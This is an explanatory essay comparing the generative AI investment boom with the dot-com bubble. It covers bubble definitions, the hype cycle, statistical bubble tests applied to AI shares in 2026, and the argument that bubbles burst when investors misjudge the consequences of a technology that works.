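# Generative AI and the dot-com bubble: why bubbles burst when the technology is real

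## The internet boom and the generative AI boom in outline

The dot-com bubble was a rise and collapse in the share prices of internet and technology companies, mostly American, between 1995 and 2002. Its name comes from the ".com" at the end of the companies' web addresses. Investors correctly expected the internet to change how people shop, read and work, but the share index most closely tied to technology still lost 78% of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. It did not return to its March 2000 level until 2015.

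Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, video or computer code after training on very large collections of material. The generative AI boom began in November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and writes text in everyday language. Investors have since put so much money into generative AI, and into the chips and buildings it runs on, that bankers, central banks and some of the industry's leaders have asked whether the boom is a second dot-com bubble.

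A bubble is a period in which an asset's price is well above its fundamental value, largely because buyers hope to resell it at a higher price. It ends in a burst, a large and lasting fall in price.

### Shares, profits and cash

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. If a bakery chain has one million shares, a person who holds 10,000 of them owns one percent of the business. The chain's market value is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares, so at $30 a share the chain is worth $30 million. The price-earnings ratio is a share's price divided by yearly profit per share. If the chain makes $2 million a year, each share earns $2, and the ratio is 15. A "forward" ratio uses forecast profit instead. If analysts expect the chain to earn $3 a share next year, its forward ratio is 10. People who buy at a high ratio are usually counting on profits to grow.

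Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on long-lived assets, such as the $4 million our chain might spend on ovens and new shops. Free cash flow is the cash left from running the business after capex. If the chain takes in $5 million more from customers than it pays for flour, wages, rent and tax, and spends $4 million on capex, its free cash flow is $1 million. Profit can be much higher than free cash flow while a company is building, because accountants spread the cost of an oven over its expected life, while the company pays for it upfront.

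Discounting converts a future payment into its value today. At a yearly rate of 10%, $100 grows to $110 in a year, so a promise of $110 a year from now is worth $100 today. More generally, a payment C due in t years is worth C / (1 + r)^t now, where r is the yearly rate. Investors use a higher rate for riskier promises. At 10%, $100 due in ten years is worth about $39 today. If the same $100 arrives five years late, it is worth about $24 today. The fundamental value of a share is the sum of all the cash it will pay its owner, with each payment discounted this way. Investors have to estimate that sum because the payments lie in the future.

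### From Netscape to the crash

Netscape made Navigator, a browser, which is a program for viewing web pages. On 9 August 1995, when the company was sixteen months old, it first sold shares to the public in an initial public offering (IPO). Navigator had more than 70% of the browser market, but Netscape had yet to make a profit, according to 1995 Blog's *The Netscape moment, 21 years on* (2016). The company offered five million shares at $28 each, and demand was so strong that trading could not begin for almost two hours. The first trade was at $71, and the shares ended the day at $58.25, more than double the offer price. The Wall Street Journal remarked that Netscape had taken "about a minute" to reach a market value of $2.7 billion, which had taken General Dynamics, a defence contractor, 43 years.

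Fortune magazine later described Netscape's initial public offering as the spark of the internet boom. Lashinsky (2015), in *Netscape IPO 20-year anniversary*, republished the magazine's interviews with the people involved. Greg Sands, Netscape's first product manager, recalled that the browser engineers knew exactly what they were building, but that it was very unclear to everyone else how the company would make money. They decided to give the browser away and sell software for web servers. Less than five years after its founding, Netscape had almost disappeared.

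Many other companies followed it to the stock market. Jay Ritter of the University of Florida, whose figures PBS published, counted 446 IPOs in 1999, fewer than the 572 in 1996, leaving out those with an offer price below $8. But buyers were more eager in 1999, when shares rose by an average of 71% on their first day of trading, against 16% in 1996. InternetNews' *Remember reality is your friend* lists 258 IPOs by internet companies in 1999 and another 54 in February and March 2000. There was one in October 2000 and none in December.

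The usual measure of the boom is the Nasdaq Composite, an index of all the shares on the Nasdaq exchange, where many technology companies list. It rose 86% in 1999, according to Goldman Sachs' *2000 dot com bubble*. On 10 March 2000 it closed at a record 5,048.62, more than double its level a year before (Lahart, *Sorting through the wreckage*, 2003). AP's *Nasdaq reaches for dot-com peak* (2013) puts the low at 1,114.11, on 9 October 2002. An investment of $1,000 in the index at the peak was then worth about $221. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies from all industries, fell 44% over the same period.

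Start-ups that had relied on selling new shares ran out of cash, and 225 internet companies failed in 2000 and 537 in 2001. Shareholders fared much worse than the companies. Between 7,000 and 10,000 internet companies existed worldwide, so a smaller share failed than the fall in prices might suggest. Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller (2006) found in *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era* that dot-com firms survived at rates equal to or higher than those in other emerging industries.

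The internet kept growing, but the Nasdaq did not pass its old record until 23 April 2015. Reuters' *Nasdaq surpasses Internet-bubble peak to set new record* (2015) describes a slow and unsteady climb, during which social media appeared and the mobile phone made Apple the most valuable company in the United States. Facebook, which did not exist in 2000, was by then the index's fourth-largest company. Walter Price, a fund manager, told Reuters that day that many fast-growing companies in 2000 had sold at 200 or 300 times the next year's earnings. Technology companies in the S&P 500 were, as a group, still about 21% below their March 2000 level.

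### From ChatGPT to the falls of 2026

ChatGPT drew an estimated 100 million visitors in January 2023, two months after its release. In 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it had about 800 million weekly users. The Economist's *Welcome to the AI trough of disillusionment* contrasted that figure with the much slower progress of companies trying to build the technology into their work.

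Programs of this kind need enormous numbers of specialised chips, most of which come from Nvidia, a Californian company that first became known for video game graphics. Its market value passed $1 trillion in 2023 and $3.3 trillion by the middle of 2024. In July 2025 it became the first company worth $4 trillion, and by October it had passed $5 trillion. Nvidia's largest customers include the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the biggest cloud data centres (warehouses of computers whose capacity other businesses rent). Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, the parent of Google, are among them. Their capital expenditure is on a scale that few industries have attempted. Microsoft alone spent almost $35 billion on AI infrastructure in the three months to the end of September 2025. At first the hyperscalers paid mainly with cash from their existing businesses, but by 2026 they were also borrowing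 heavily.

Some investors were already using the word "bubble" in the summer of 2024. *Generative AI is getting kicked off its pedestal* (Goldman, 2024) collected examples, including a warning from the venture capital firm Sequoia that the AI bubble was reaching a tipping point. The share prices of Western AI companies fell by about 10% within a month or so (The Economist, *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, 2024), but later recovered.

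In 2025 talk of an AI bubble spread well beyond a few sceptics. In January a cheaply built Chinese chatbot, DeepSeek, performed about as well as far more expensive American systems, and Nvidia lost 17% of its market value, about $600 billion, in one day. Ray Dalio, founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater, called the level of investment "very similar" to that of the dot-com years. In August Altman said he believed there was an AI bubble. In October the Bank of England warned that share prices could fall sharply if AI disappointed investors, and the International Monetary Fund backed the warning. Jamie Dimon, head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, said the same month that AI was real and that some of the money invested in it would be wasted.

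AI shares reached record prices in 2026 and then fell steeply, in South Korea over the summer, in China by October and in the United States in November. The S&P 500 fell at least 10% from its high, and the Nasdaq-100, an index of the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange, fell nearly 20%.

### Two questions and the hype cycle

Whether the AI boom resembles the internet boom in its prices, profits, spending and number of users is a separate question from what makes a bubble burst when the technology behind it works. Showing that the booms look alike would not explain why internet shares collapsed. If they collapsed because interest rates had risen, for example, a close likeness between the booms would be little help in predicting whether or when AI shares must fall, and two booms that looked quite different could still end for the same reason.

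Many people in the technology industry have a ready answer to both questions, which is that every important technology goes through the same ups and downs. They usually have in mind the hype cycle, a chart that Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology, introduced in 1995. Time runs along the bottom of the chart, and the height of the curve stands for how much attention and expectation a technology attracts. Gartner divides the curve into five stages:

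1. Innovation trigger. A breakthrough or early demonstration brings publicity, often before anyone can buy a usable product.
2. Peak of inflated expectations. The press reports some successes, often alongside scores of failures. Some companies act and many wait.
3. Trough of disillusionment. Trials disappoint, interest wanes, and suppliers merge or fail.
4. Slope of enlightenment. Better versions of the product appear, and more companies learn what it is good for.
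5. Plateau of productivity. Mainstream use takes off.

According to *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003), often fewer than 5% of potential users have adopted a technology when the slope of enlightenment begins, and about 30% have when the plateau of productivity begins. A normal technology takes five to eight years to go through the cycle, and a slow one, such as the internet or e-mail, takes one or two decades. Linden and Fenn argue that most technologies follow this pattern because people react to novelty in much the same way, whatever the novelty is.

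Linden and Fenn also allow many exceptions. "Phoenix" technologies, which they say include artificial intelligence, repeatedly swing between enthusiasm and disappointment. "Ghosts" work but never find enough customers, and others go extinct when a rival overtakes them. "Fast-track" technologies such as text messaging skip both the peak and the trough, yet Linden and Fenn still describe them as going through the cycle. With so many exceptions, it is hard to name a technology whose history would contradict the model. A Gartner speaker in *Understanding the Hype Cycle* was more cautious, and said only that a technology "might" eventually reach the plateau.

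*8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), by the venture capitalist Michael Mullany, reviewed two decades of Gartner's hype-cycle charts. The Economist later extended the work with more data, tracing technologies from one year's chart to the next. It estimated that perhaps a fifth go from excitement through despondency to widespread use. Some, such as cloud computing and solar power, spread without a bust. Of the technologies that do fall into despondency, about six in ten never recover.

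Some evidence supports the hype cycle. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a 2020 study by Kaivo-Oja of 151 emerging technologies, most of which reportedly moved through all five stages. Shi and Herniman, in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution* (2023), describe work by Alkemade and Suurs, who analysed several thousand public statements about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008 and found signs of the pattern in all three fuels they followed. But van Lente and colleagues compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors in *Comparing technological hype cycles* (2013) and concluded that hype patterns "vary a lot".

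Part of the disagreement comes from the measurements. Researchers have counted patents, press coverage and web searches, none of which quite captures expectation. Gartner's own analysts place each technology on the curve by consensus, and in the early stages they rely more on the amount of hype than on the product's maturity. Shi and Herniman add that most academic work has checked only whether hype cycles exist, not why hype rises and falls. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) reviewed this literature in *The hype cycle model* and favoured treating hype as occurring within the ordinary S-shaped curve of adoption, in which use spreads slowly, then quickly, then levels off. The safest reading is that surges of excitement followed by disappointment are common and that recovery is far from assured. The Economist's estimate deserves more weight on recovery than the figure of 151 because it counts the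 technologies that never came back, though it too depends on Gartner's judgement of where each one stood.

Gartner's hype cycle is a poor guide to share prices. According to Goldman, Gartner placed generative AI past the peak and heading for the trough in August 2024. In 2025 John Lovelock, a Gartner analyst, told The Economist that many company bosses were sliding into the trough. Over roughly the same period, Nvidia's market value rose from about $3.3 trillion to more than $5 trillion. Gartner (2026) still described investment in AI as strong in October, while the returns to the companies using it remained uneven. Customers can be disappointed with a technology for a year or more while investors keep bidding up its suppliers' shares.

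## What counts as a bubble, and whether one can be detected in time

Because public attention is such a poor guide to share prices, economists who look for bubbles start with the price itself. They split it into two parts:

P = F + B

P is the price, F is the fundamental value, and B is the bubble part, the amount buyers pay above F. If a share in the bakery chain sells for $30 and its future cash is worth $20 today, the bubble part is $10. Anyone can look up the price, but the fundamental value has to be estimated, and most arguments about whether a bubble exists are about that estimate.

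### Definitions in use

Under the simplest definition, a share is in a bubble whenever B is large for any reason, including an honest mistake. If investors buy shares in the bakery chain expecting it to open 100 shops and it opens ten, they have paid too much, even if none of them planned to resell.

The economist Joseph Stiglitz's definition of a bubble includes investors' reason for buying. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) summarises it as a price that is high today because investors expect it to be higher tomorrow, not because of fundamentals. If one person had bought Netscape on its first day of trading for the profits it might make in ten years, and another had bought it to sell within a week, only the second would have been contributing to a bubble in Stiglitz's sense.

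Robert Shiller of Yale University defines a bubble by how it spreads. In his 2013 Nobel lecture, *Speculative Asset Prices*, news of rising prices excites investors, and their enthusiasm "spreads by psychological contagion from person to person", along with stories that might justify the rise. Eugene Fama of the University of Chicago, who shared that year's prize, uses a stricter definition in *Two Pillars of Asset Pricing* (2013). He defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline", so a price rise doesn't count as a bubble if nobody could have predicted the fall.

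Statisticians often look for bubbles without considering motives or fundamental value. They call a price "explosive" when its growth keeps accelerating, and they treat an explosive spell as a sign of a bubble. The test needs only a record of prices, so a central bank can run it every month.

### A bubble with no mistake in it

In a rational bubble, every buyer knows that the share costs more than its fundamental value. They buy anyway, because the likely gain makes up for the risk of a burst.

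Suppose investors require a return of 5% a year, and the bubble part has a 20% chance of vanishing in any given year. If it survives, it grows at some rate g. Investors will hold it only if its average value a year from now is 5% higher than its value today:

0.8 × B × (1 + g) + 0.2 × 0 = 1.05 × B

So 1 + g = 1.05 / 0.8 = 1.3125, and the bubble must grow by about 31% a year for as long as it lasts. Investors would sell if they expected slower growth, and bid up the price today if they expected faster growth.

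A share might have a fundamental value of $20 and a bubble part of $10. The company pays no dividends yet, and its fundamental value grows by 5% a year. The bubble has about a one in three chance of surviving for five years. If it did, the fundamental value would then be about $25.50 and the bubble part about $39, so a burst would wipe out 60% of the price, compared with a third at the start. The total price would have risen 14% in the first year and 19% in the fifth.

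Diba and Grossman (1988), in *On the Inception of Rational Bubbles in Stock Prices*, showed that any rational bubble eventually bursts and never restarts. It can't restart because, in the sum above, 31% growth on zero is still zero. For the same reason, the bubble must exist from the first day of trading. That might describe an internet company that listed in 1999, but it doesn't fit an older company whose shares took off years after listing very well.

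A rational bubble would also fail Fama's test. Its buyers earn 5% a year on average across the gains and the bursts, so the price can be far above fundamental value without any predictable loss.

### Fama's objection

To show that a price is wrong, an economist needs a model of the right price. If the market price differs from the model's, either the market or the model is wrong. Fama named this the joint hypothesis problem, and his *My Life in Finance* traces it to a review he published in 1970. Any test of whether markets price shares correctly also tests some theory about the return investors require for bearing risk. In *Fama Interview in FAJ* (2015), he said that the two "can never be separated".

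Small differences in assumptions can determine whether the bakery chain's share price contains a bubble. Suppose the chain will pay its owners $1 a share next year, and that payment will grow at a steady rate g forever. If investors require a return of r, the share is worth 1 / (r − g). With a required return of 10% and growth of 5%, that is $20, so a price of $30 contains a $10 bubble. But if growth will be 6.7%, or if investors accept a return of 8.3%, the share is worth about $30 and there is no bubble. Differences this small are hard to settle even for a bakery, and the range of reasonable forecasts is much wider for a new technology. Some economists also argue that investors who are still learning about a technology can push prices up and down without any bubble.

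Fama also complains that people remember only the warnings that came true. "I think most bubbles are twenty-twenty hindsight," he said in a 2010 interview that Econlib quotes. He wanted a systematic way to identify bubbles before they burst.

### What followed forty steep rises

Greenwood, Shleifer and You tried to meet that demand in *Bubbles for Fama* (2018). They collected every case in which a US industry's shares had risen steeply and looked at what happened next, without trying to estimate fundamental value.

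The study covers American companies from 1926 to 2014, divided into 48 industries. To count as a run-up, an industry's shares had to return at least 100% over two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. They also had to return at least 50% over five years, which excluded industries that were only recovering from a slump. A crash was defined as a fall of 40% or more that began at any point in the following two years.

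They found 40 run-ups, of which 21 ended in a crash and 19 did not. Over the two years after a run-up, the average industry did no better or worse than the market, so Fama was right that a steep rise does not, on average, lead to poor returns. But the industries that crashed lost 42% over those two years, while the others gained 46%.

Computer software appears in the sample three times. After its run-up in 1978 it rose another 128% in two years, and after its run-up in 1992 it rose another 42%. Two years after the signal of March 1999, it was down 36%.

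The chance of a crash rose sharply with the size of the run-up. For comparison, an American industry picked at random had a 14% chance of crashing within two years.

| Minimum rise over two years | US run-ups | US run-ups that crashed | Average US return over the next two years, relative to the market | Run-ups abroad that crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | +3% | 36% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | +1% | 42% |
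| 100% | 40 | 53% | 0% | 50% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | −14% | 53% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | −10% | 67% |

The last column comes from a separate sample of industries outside the United States between 1987 and 2012. Average returns after the largest American run-ups look poor, but there are so few cases that this could be due to chance.

Knowing that a crash is likely doesn't tell investors when it will come. In the 21 American cases that crashed, prices peaked on average six months after the run-up first met the definition, and rose another 30% in between. Software shares rose another 59% in the 11 months after March 1999, and computer hardware shares rose another 113% in 17 months. Investors who sold at the signal missed those gains, but two years later they were still better off than if they had held on. Those who bet on a fall, by borrowing shares and selling them, might have run out of money before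 it came.

Greenwood and colleagues also found that run-ups crashed more often when prices had become more volatile, the rise had sped up towards the end, many companies were issuing new shares, and the youngest companies' shares had risen most. In March 1999, 48% of software companies had either listed or issued at least 5% more shares within the past year. Heavy trading did not distinguish the run-ups that crashed from the rest, since it was common in both. Sales growth did not distinguish them in the American data either, which matters for AI because the most common reply to talk of an AI bubble is that the leading companies' sales are growing fast.

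Forty cases is a small sample, and the cases are not independent of one another. Four are parts of the technology boom of the late 1990s, and another four belong to the boom that ended in 1929. The study's statistics allow for this, and similar results from abroad support the finding. The larger limit, which the study acknowledges, is that a high chance of a crash does not prove that the price was wrong, because investors may reasonably pay a lot for a promising industry and then learn something disappointing. The study is therefore good evidence that steep rises are dangerous, but much weaker evidence of how large B was.

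### How tests for explosive prices work

In 2015, Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu published the most widely used statistical test for bubbles. It checks for accelerating price growth, as in the worked example above, where a share's annual gain increased from 14% to 19% over four years.

Most of the time, a share price behaves much like a random walk, which means that the size of its next move has nothing to do with how high it already is. In a growing bubble the height does matter, because the bubble part takes up more of the price each year and pulls the whole price up faster. The test works like this:

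1. Take a stretch of monthly prices, and measure whether higher prices tended to come before larger rises.
2. Keep the last month fixed, repeat the measurement from many different starting months, and keep the strongest result.
3. Do the same to thousands of random walks generated by a computer. If fewer than 5% of them give a result as strong, chance is an unlikely explanation.
4. Move the last month forward by one and start again. The bubble begins in the month when the result first passes the threshold, and it ends when the result drops back below it.

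Trying many starting months helps the test find a short bubble after a long calm, or a second bubble after an earlier one has burst.

Fama's objection still applies even though the test never uses an estimate of fundamental value, because the test relies on an implicit model of fair prices. It assumes that a fair price follows a random walk, but if a company's expected profits are accelerating, its fair price may accelerate too. Wang and Chen warn that the test cannot tell explosive fundamentals from a bubble.

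### The disagreement over AI shares

In 2026 two groups of researchers published tests of AI shares and came to different conclusions.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* that the standard test fails in the cases where people most want to use it. A general-purpose technology raises dividend growth for some years, and then the effect fades. Investors who expect this bid up prices in advance, so prices climb faster and faster relative to dividends and later come back down, even though B is zero. They simulated such markets and found that the test, which should have raised a false alarm in about 5% of them, did so in 93% when applied to prices and in 100% when applied to the ratio of prices to dividends.

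Their remedy is to estimate the effect of technology and subtract it. For the Nasdaq Composite, they measured how the index moved with investment in information technology, patents granted and productivity in years they assume were free of bubbles. They used 1975 to 1990 to study the dot-com years and 2006 to 2019 to study the AI years. They then calculated what the index should have been in later years and tested the gap between that and its actual level. For individual companies, they used revenue and research spending per share.

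Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, corrected a different fault. Older tests assume that the usual size of price swings stays the same, so a spell of wild trading can look like a bubble. Sarkar and Wells allowed that size to change, and ignored any signal that lasted less than two months. For the period from 2022 to 2026, an older test found bubbles in 11 of the 12 technology companies they studied, and theirs found them in six. They did not adjust for revenue, investment or anything else about the companies.

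The table compares their results for the seven largest American technology companies and two chipmakers, Taiwan's TSMC and America's Micron, which makes memory chips.

| Company | Chen and colleagues, unadjusted | Chen and colleagues, adjusted for technology | Sarkar and Wells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Bubble | None | Ongoing since October 2025 |
| Nvidia | Bubble | None | Over by autumn 2024 |
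| Microsoft | Bubble | None | None |
| Tesla | Bubble | Bubble | June 2020 to March 2021 |
| Apple | None | Bubble | None |
| Amazon | None | None | None |
| Meta | None | None | Brief |
| TSMC | Not tested | Not tested | Ongoing since September 2025 |
| Micron | Not tested | Not tested | Ongoing since October 2025 |

The two groups agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Neither found a bubble in the Nasdaq as a whole during the AI years, and both found one in Tesla. They disagree most about Alphabet, perhaps partly because Chen and colleagues' data ended in December 2025 and so covered only about three months of the bubble that Sarkar and Wells describe.

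The rest of the conflict comes from what each group counts as fundamental. Chen and colleagues treat spending on technology as evidence of value. In their estimates for 2006 to 2019, a 10% rise in investment in information technology goes with a rise of about 23% in the fair level of the Nasdaq, if nothing else changes. On that basis, the index was on average about 17% below its fair level between 2020 and 2025. But excitement about AI may have caused some of the investment, and a data centre that nobody will need raises the estimate of fair value as much as one that will be full of customers. Chen and colleagues accept this, and say that their result for the AI years limits how much acceleration is left unexplained but does not prove that there was no speculation. The same doubt applies to research spending by single companies, which is much weaker evidence of value than revenue because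 it shows only that managers expect a return.

Sarkar and Wells err in the other direction, since they count any long acceleration as a bubble, whatever its cause. They link Micron's rise to a shortage of the memory chips that AI systems need. If the shortage lasts, Micron's profits may justify its share price. Micron is still their strongest case. For most of the other companies, their estimates for 2022 to 2026 were also compatible with an ordinary random walk. The end of a bubble, as their test defines it, also need not mean a burst. By that test, Nvidia's bubble had ended by the autumn of 2024, but the company was worth far more a year later.

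Wang and Chen, who reviewed the evidence in May 2026 without running new tests, think it is a mistake to give one verdict for the whole industry, so they divide it into layers, from chips and data centres to the companies that develop AI models and those that build products on top of them. They found the most solid support among the big listed suppliers, such as Nvidia, which had just reported quarterly revenue of $81.6 billion. They saw signs of a bubble in privately held model developers with very high valuations, in software companies with thin profits, and in speculative data-centre projects. Sarkar and Wells found almost the reverse, with bubbles in large, profitable companies, but they could not have found one in a private company, because its shares have no daily price to test. Wang and Chen can assess private companies, but only by making judgements about future cash, so Fama's objection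 applies in full.

The dot-com years offer a check because their outcome is known. Wang and Chen give no dates, but conclude from earlier research that many internet shares cost more than any plausible future cash could justify. The unadjusted test in Chen and colleagues signals a bubble in May 1996 and again from November 1999 to March 2000. After their adjustment, only December 1999 to March 2000 remains. Any investment caused by the boom itself would have made this signal harder to find, which counts in its favour. But it meets only the loosest of the usual statistical thresholds, and it disappears when Chen and colleagues use slightly different years for their estimates.

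Sarkar and Wells date the same bubble from April 1995 to September 2000, so the two methods' start dates differ by more than four years. Neither date would have helped an investor much. A warning in December 1999 would have come only three months before the peak, and investors could easily have dismissed it because it depended on the choice of years. In April 1995, four months before Netscape first sold shares, the Nasdaq was below 1,000, so anyone who sold on that signal would have got a lower price than at the bottom of the crash in October 2002.

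## The argument that bubbles burst because a real technology was misunderstood

A statistical test can date a bubble, but it doesn't show why the bubble burst. The usual explanation of the dot-com crash is "irrational exuberance", a phrase that Alan Greenspan, then head of America's central bank, used in 1996. Shiller later used it as a book title and, as quoted in Economic Historian's *The Narrative Life of a Bubble*, explained it as "wishful thinking on the part of investors". But the investors' biggest hope for the internet came true.

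Another explanation starts from that fact. It has five premises:

1. In several famous busts, the technology went on to do what its enthusiasts had promised.
2. Exaggeration of what the technology could do therefore cannot, by itself, explain the fall in prices.
3. A share price also depends on what investors infer about how much demand there will be, how soon it will come, which companies will profit and how long the equipment will last.
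4. Before the bust, investors widely shared such inferences, and the inferences were wrong.
5. The burst is the correction of those inferences.

The argument distinguishes between two mistakes, overhype and misjudged implications. Overhype is an exaggerated claim about what a technology can do. Investors who misjudge the implications are right about the technology but wrong about demand, timing, profits or equipment.

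The idea has no clear originator, and at least one investor stated much of it before the crash. Howard Marks, co-founder of the investment firm Oaktree, told clients in a memo on 2 January 2000, ten weeks before the Nasdaq peaked, that he had "absolutely no doubt" that the internet and telecommunications were revolutionising life (Oaktree, 2000). He wrote that the challenge was "figuring out who the winners will be" and what a stake in them was worth. In *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), a book on the financial history of new technologies, Goldfarb and Kirsch write that a boom and a bust will follow if hopeful beliefs are both pervasive and "in hindsight, misplaced".

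Others have applied the same reasoning to AI. The writer Noah Smith, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge, expects a bust when people realise "they don't really know how to use AI productively", then a slow revival as they learn. The economist Jared Bernstein said in Krugman (2026), *bubbel trubbel*, that AI was "probably a bubble" and also likely to raise productivity significantly.

### How a share can lose most of its value while the technology works

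Suppose a company will earn its owners a single profit of $100. If investors expect the money in five years and require a return of 10% a year, they will pay 100 / 1.1^5, or about $62. If they then learn it will take 15 years, the same profit is worth 100 / 1.1^15, or about $24. The price falls by 61%, even though the investors were right about the technology and the size of the profit.

The price drops as soon as investors change their minds, which may be long before the fifth year. The proportion they lose depends only on the length of the delay, d, and the return they require, r:

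Loss = 1 − 1 / (1 + r)^d

At a 10% discount rate, a ten-year delay reduces the present value of a profit by 61%, whether investors first expected the money in two years or in twenty. At 15%, which they might require from a riskier company, the delay reduces it by 75%. A larger profit can make up for the delay, but at 10% it would have to be $259 instead of $100.

Other errors reduce the value further. If the profit comes ten years late and is also half as large, because fewer customers buy or a rival takes some of them, it is worth $12 today, a fall of 81%. If the company must also spend $20 of the remaining $50 on replacing equipment that wore out early, it is worth $7, a fall of 88%. Errors of this kind are large enough to account for the Nasdaq's 78% fall in the dot-com crash, though the arithmetic can't show that they caused it.

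The early telephone business is an example in the other direction. In mid-1879 National Bell, the company built on Alexander Graham Bell's invention, could get only $50 for shares with a face value of $100. Then Western Union, the leading telegraph company, settled its legal dispute with National Bell and agreed to stay out of the telephone business. Within months, as Goldfarb and Kirsch recount, the last of the same shares sold for $600. The telephone had hardly changed, but investors had a much better idea of who would profit from it.

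eToys, which sold toys online, shows how much the two judgements can differ. In February 2000 its share price valued it at $7.7 billion, 35% more than Toys "R" Us, the leading chain of toy shops. eToys had revenue of $30 million in 1999, which Toys "R" Us took in a single day, and Toys "R" Us made a profit of $376 million that year. To match Toys "R" Us's ratio of market value to profit, eToys would have needed about $500 million in annual profit, roughly 17 times its entire revenue.

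Goldfarb and Kirsch call the story that filled this gap "get big fast". A company would lose money to attract visitors, its costs would fall as it grew, and profits would follow. eToys shares fell from $86 to $6.25 by November 2000 and later to nine cents, and the company closed in March 2001. Shoppers did move online, but Toys "R" Us didn't go bankrupt until 2017, mainly because of general retailers such as Walmart and Amazon. Someone who bought eToys shares in February 2000 could have been right that the internet would help to ruin Toys "R" Us and still have lost their whole investment.

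### Whether the technologies delivered

Many bubbles have formed around technologies that worked. *The Bubble Triangle*, a historical study, lists railways, bicycles, cars and optical fibre as examples. Radio is another. Shares in the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), the leading American radio company, rose from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929, then fell to $15 in 1932. Even with dividends included, they did not recover until the 1960s, when RCA was earning most of its money from television.

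Enthusiasts could be right about a technology at a very bad time to invest in it. In late 2000 the writer George Gilder declared that optical fibre was transforming culture, economics and politics, and Bloomberg Government's *‘I Believe It’s a Bubble’* (2025) acknowledges that he had reason to be optimistic. The Nasdaq nevertheless kept falling for almost two more years.

These cases show that a bubble can burst even when the technology does not fail, but not that most bursts are like this, because people remember railways and radio partly for their success. Of the technologies The Economist tracked, most of those that fell out of favour never recovered.

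The AI industry of the 1980s is the usual example of a technology that fell short. Its main product was the expert system, a program that applied rules gathered from human specialists to problems such as finding a fault in a machine. Jerry Kaplan co-founded Teknowledge, one of the companies that started the boom. According to the Computer History Museum's *Is Today's AI Boom Different?* (2025), he believes the business collapsed because expert systems couldn't do what their makers had promised.

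Many of these programs ran on Lisp machines, expensive computers designed for Lisp, the programming language that AI researchers favoured. The machines worked well but lost their market to cheaper general-purpose computers, so the mistake was about competition and the useful life of the equipment, not about whether it worked. Symbolics, which made Lisp machines, filed for bankruptcy protection in 1993. Two years later its assets sold for about $535,000, and shareholders got nothing. These details come from Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a Chinese study whose title means roughly "We studied 914 AI companies and came to understand bubbles afresh". Kaplan, too, blames mistaken assumptions in the business model as well as weak technology. Even the standard case of overhype therefore involved mistakes about both business and technology.

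Attendance at the main American AI conference fell from 5,334 in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993, so people left the field along with the money. Internet use, by contrast, kept growing after the dot-com bubble burst in 2000. If people keep adopting a technology throughout a burst, the technology itself is unlikely to have been the main problem, though investors can apply this test only after they have lost their money.

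Some critics of today's boom expect AI to disappoint as expert systems did. In a 2025 working paper, the economist Storm predicts that four factors will soon end the "irrational enthusiasm" for spending on AI infrastructure. Storm discusses the false statements that AI models produce and the limits of making models larger, but also price wars and Chinese competition, which could ruin investors however good the models become.

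### Exaggerated profits and missed dates

Companies exaggerate their future sales as readily as their products. During the internet boom, the telecommunications company WorldCom claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, according to Fortune (2025). At that rate, traffic would have grown more than twelvefold a year, but it was only doubling each year. In 2026 SpaceX, which makes AI models as well as rockets, predicted that it could eventually make $26.5 trillion from selling AI, more than the yearly output of China's economy (Landymore, 2026, *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble*).

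Both claims are hype in the everyday sense of the word. If hype includes exaggerations about money, then it can explain the dot-com crash, and the second premise is true only because of its narrower definition of the word. Separating claims about the technology from claims about money is still useful, because different evidence exposes each mistake. An engineer could test SpaceX's models, find that they did everything the company said, and learn almost nothing about whether anyone would pay $26.5 trillion for them.

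The argument works best when the product already does its job at the height of the boom. In 1999 people could already buy toys from eToys, and only the profit was missing. A promise to deliver a technology by a certain date is harder to classify. In 2016 Ford said that it would offer a car without a steering wheel or pedals in 2021. It did not, and in 2022 Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, the company developing their self-driving technology. A belief that such cars would exist by 2021 was wrong about both the timing and what the technology could do in 2021.

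Huxiu published the study of 914 companies on 3 December 2026. The Chinese media team Dongcha Beating had built a database of AI companies, their funding and what became of them. The database includes 239 public promises or predictions that named a target year. The oldest is from 1958, when the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39.

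People kept 13 of the 239 promises on time and five late, and the late ones took between 1.8 and 3.7 times as long as promised. They partly kept another 17, and 89 remain unmet. For half of those 89, at least 3.7 times the promised time has already passed. Dongcha Beating puts the share kept on time at about 10%. That matches 13 of the 124 promises in these four groups, so the calculation probably leaves out the other 115, some of which may not be due yet. Including them would lower the share to 5%.

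The sample is also lopsided. Elon Musk made 78 of the promises, and 95 concern self-driving vehicles, six of which were kept. A search for famous predictions will find many bold ones, since cautious forecasts rarely make news. The database is decent evidence that prominent AI timetables have been far too optimistic, especially for self-driving cars, but a poor basis for predicting how late the next AI product will be. Not every timetable was an honest mistake. Dongcha Beating describes optimistic dates as a way to raise money before the technology is ready.

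Self-driving cars also show that a prediction can get the date wrong without the idea being false. In 2025 dollars, the self-driving companies in the database raised $11.1 billion in 2021, $1.7 billion in 2023 and $18.7 billion in the first eleven months of 2026. But when funding recovered, it went to different companies. Cruise, the best-funded developer between 2016 and 2021, lost a total of more than $10 billion, while its rival Waymo received 68% of the funding from 2024 to 2026.

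### Whether anyone could have known

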